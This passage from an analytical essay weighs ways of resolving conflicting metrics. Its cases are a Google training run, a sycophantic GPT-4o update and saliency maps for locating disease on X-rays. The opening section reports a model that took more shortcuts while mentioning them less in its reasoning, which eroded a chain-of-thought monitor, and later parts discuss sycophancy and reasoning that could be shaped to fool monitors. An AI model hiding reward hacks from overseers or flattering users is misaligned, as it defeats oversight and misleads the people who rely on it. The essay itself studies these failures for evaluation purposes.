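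The number of shortcuts the model took openly may have fallen by much less than the 61% fall in the word count. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by 26%, in line with the features in its solutions. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the fall in the word count would have other causes. For example, the model may have used fewer such words each time, or considered and rejected shortcuts less often.

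A monitor that relies on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. The penalty therefore seems to have made this monitor less effective while improving a metric that someone might use to check the model's behaviour.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because it covers only what the model wrote.

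The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so nobody released a model because of the word count. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Saliency maps for chest X-rays

In medicine, the clearest conflict between metrics comes from saliency maps. These maps were designed to explain a classifier, but researchers often use them to show where a disease appears on a scan. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia.

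The study used four criteria: localisation, the weight-randomisation test from the 2018 sanity checks, repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability measured whether two separately trained copies of a network gave similar maps, and reproducibility measured whether two different network designs did.

XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, ranked first on localisation, repeatability and reproducibility for both diseases. But it failed the weight randomisation test for both, while GradCAM, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM passed. None of the eight methods met all four criteria.

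To measure localisation, Arun and colleagues treated each pixel as a case to flag and calculated AUPRC. They compared the saliency methods with networks trained to locate the disease, and with a baseline that gave every patient the same answer, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data.

| Method | AUPRC, pneumothorax | AUPRC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | .404 | .596 |
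| XRAI | .224 | .519 |
| Average outline | .142 | .465 |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients (worst of the eight) | .024 | .160 |

XRAI was the only saliency method that clearly beat the average outline. The comparison with the specialised networks is less fair, because those networks learned from outlined images while the classifiers learned only from labels for whether each patient had the disease.

XRAI's failure on weight randomisation is also questionable. A method passed only if its map changed at least as much after full randomisation as it typically did between two different X-rays. This is a strict standard, because both maps come from the same image. XRAI also located both diseases significantly better with trained networks than with random ones, so its maps must depend partly on the weights.

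Guided Backprop had the opposite problem for pneumonia. It passed because its maps changed, but they located the disease no better with a trained network than with a random one. It had failed the test in 2018, while the plain gradient, which failed here for pneumothorax, had passed. Julius Adebayo worked on both studies, so even people who know the test well can get different verdicts when the images and the pass mark change.

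A good score for repeatability or reproducibility can also mislead. The average outline, like the central blob researchers use as a dummy map, never changes, so it would score a perfect 1 on both, compared with .49 to .84 for XRAI.

Arun and colleagues recommend using a specialised network if the aim is to locate a disease. Other researchers have continued to use XRAI. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024) describes a tuberculosis detector for US-bound immigrants and refugees, and uses XRAI alongside GradCAM to explore where abnormalities might be. The researchers had no outlines to check the maps against and called this step primarily exploratory, so it isn't an example of a failed choice.

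### What the four views would have advised

The table applies each view to the information that people had, or could have collected, when they had to choose.

| View | GPT-4o update | Google's penalty | Locating disease on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the metrics | Launch, unless the testers' doubts carry a lot of weight | Keep or drop the penalty, depending on which metrics are included | Choose XRAI, which leads on three of four criteria |
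| Let a failed test rule a tool out | Launch under the rules of the time, but probably delay under the later ones | Drop the penalty if the rule forbids any rise in shortcuts | Reject XRAI for failing weight randomisation, or reject all eight methods if every criterion is required |
| Test the metrics first | Delay until an eval can detect sycophancy | Stop using the word count to measure behaviour | Stop using repeatability and reproducibility to choose a method |
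| Judge each tool by its task | Launch if users' approval is the test, but delay if the quality of personal advice is | Drop the penalty, since the reasoning now reveals fewer shortcuts | Use a network trained to locate the disease |

Combining the metrics would have worked worst for GPT-4o. If the update had raised the average of the other scores by .02 and lowered the testers' rating by .1, the combined score would have favoured the old version only with more than a sixth of the weight on the testers' rating. That rating would have had 1% of the weight as one of a hundred equally weighted scores.

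Whether Google's figures show a net improvement also depends on which metrics are averaged. Averaging the 61% fall in shortcut words and the 26% rise in shortcut features gives a net improvement of 17.5%. Including the 225% rise in the share of silent shortcuts gives a net deterioration of about 63%. These percentages are not really comparable, but a dashboard could easily average them.

A veto works only if someone has already identified the danger. OpenAI's blocking evals did not cover sycophancy, so a strict veto based on them would not have stopped the update. A danger can also remain unidentified after a release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, which could make that reasoning less reliable for monitors. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures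 it did not exist yet. Giving human testers a veto helps with unforeseen problems, but their objections may be too vague to act on.

OpenAI could probably have found the gap in its evals with little effort through meta-evaluation. It could have instructed an existing model to flatter people, then checked whether the evals scored it lower than the normal version. If they didn't, good scores for the update would have been no evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI could also have asked paid testers to rate the flattering version, which would have shown whether flattery gets more thumbs-up ratings, without exposing ordinary users to it.

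The GPT-4o update also shows a weakness of task trials, which may test the wrong tasks if developers don't know what people use a tool for. The A/B test involved real users and the real product, yet its results supported the launch. It measured whether people liked the answers, while much of the harm concerned people who wanted advice or emotional support. OpenAI says this use had not been a primary focus and that the company had not fully recognised how common it had become.

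For X-rays, the task view gives the clearest answer only if the task is to locate the disease. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier relies on an irrelevant tag would learn nothing from a separate network that outlines the lungs. It would need a test with planted tags, and none of the four criteria measures how well a map would do on such a test.

### Limits of the comparison

Hindsight makes each view look better than it would have in practice, because once the fault is known, it is easy to choose a veto that would have caught it, a weight that would have reversed the average, or a trial that would have measured the right thing. A fairer comparison would require supporters of each view to write down their rules before seeing the results. Even then, some advice would be ambiguous. For example, a supporter of vetoes could reject XRAI for failing the weight randomisation test,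 or decide that this test was too doubtful to use.

Three or four cases chosen because their metrics conflicted also cannot show which view usually leads to the best choice. Only OpenAI's decision led to a product that its developer had to withdraw. Google's training run never reached release, and Arun and colleagues compared methods but did not report a hospital that chose badly. The collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B would add another experiment rather than a real purchase or launch, and DeepMind based its decision about SAEs partly on a task trial.

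Companies also decide which failures to publish. OpenAI's change affected so many people that the company could hardly have hidden it, and Google reported a run that had no effect on its products. Failures that users did not notice, or that companies fixed before launch, may go unreported. Both accounts come from the companies involved. Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, although Lambert thinks it was a training and evaluation error.

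The most important missing number is how many good choices a veto would have blocked. Lambert says models that feel odd are common, and cites Claude 3.7, which many programmers considered worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved strangely. Testers may therefore feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and nobody has much reason to publish an investigation when those worries prove unfounded.

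A veto for testers could stop many good updates. Suppose a company considers 100 updates, of which 5 are bad, and its testers have doubts about 4 of the bad ones and 19 of the 95 good ones. A veto would stop 23 updates, only 4 of them bad. This would be worthwhile if one bad launch does more damage than delaying about five good ones. If the testers doubted only 5 of the good updates, the veto would be much easier to justify. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its account doesn't include how often testers raised concerns about the others.

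Lambert quotes a rule from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that anecdotes are usually right when they disagree with the data. The GPT-4o update fits this rule, but people are more likely to remember cases that fit it than cases that don't. A company could test the rule by recording every tester's objections before a launch, along with the metrics and its decision, then checking months later whether the objections or the metrics had been right. It would also have to investigate some of the updates it blocked, for instance through small trials, or it would never learn which were safe.
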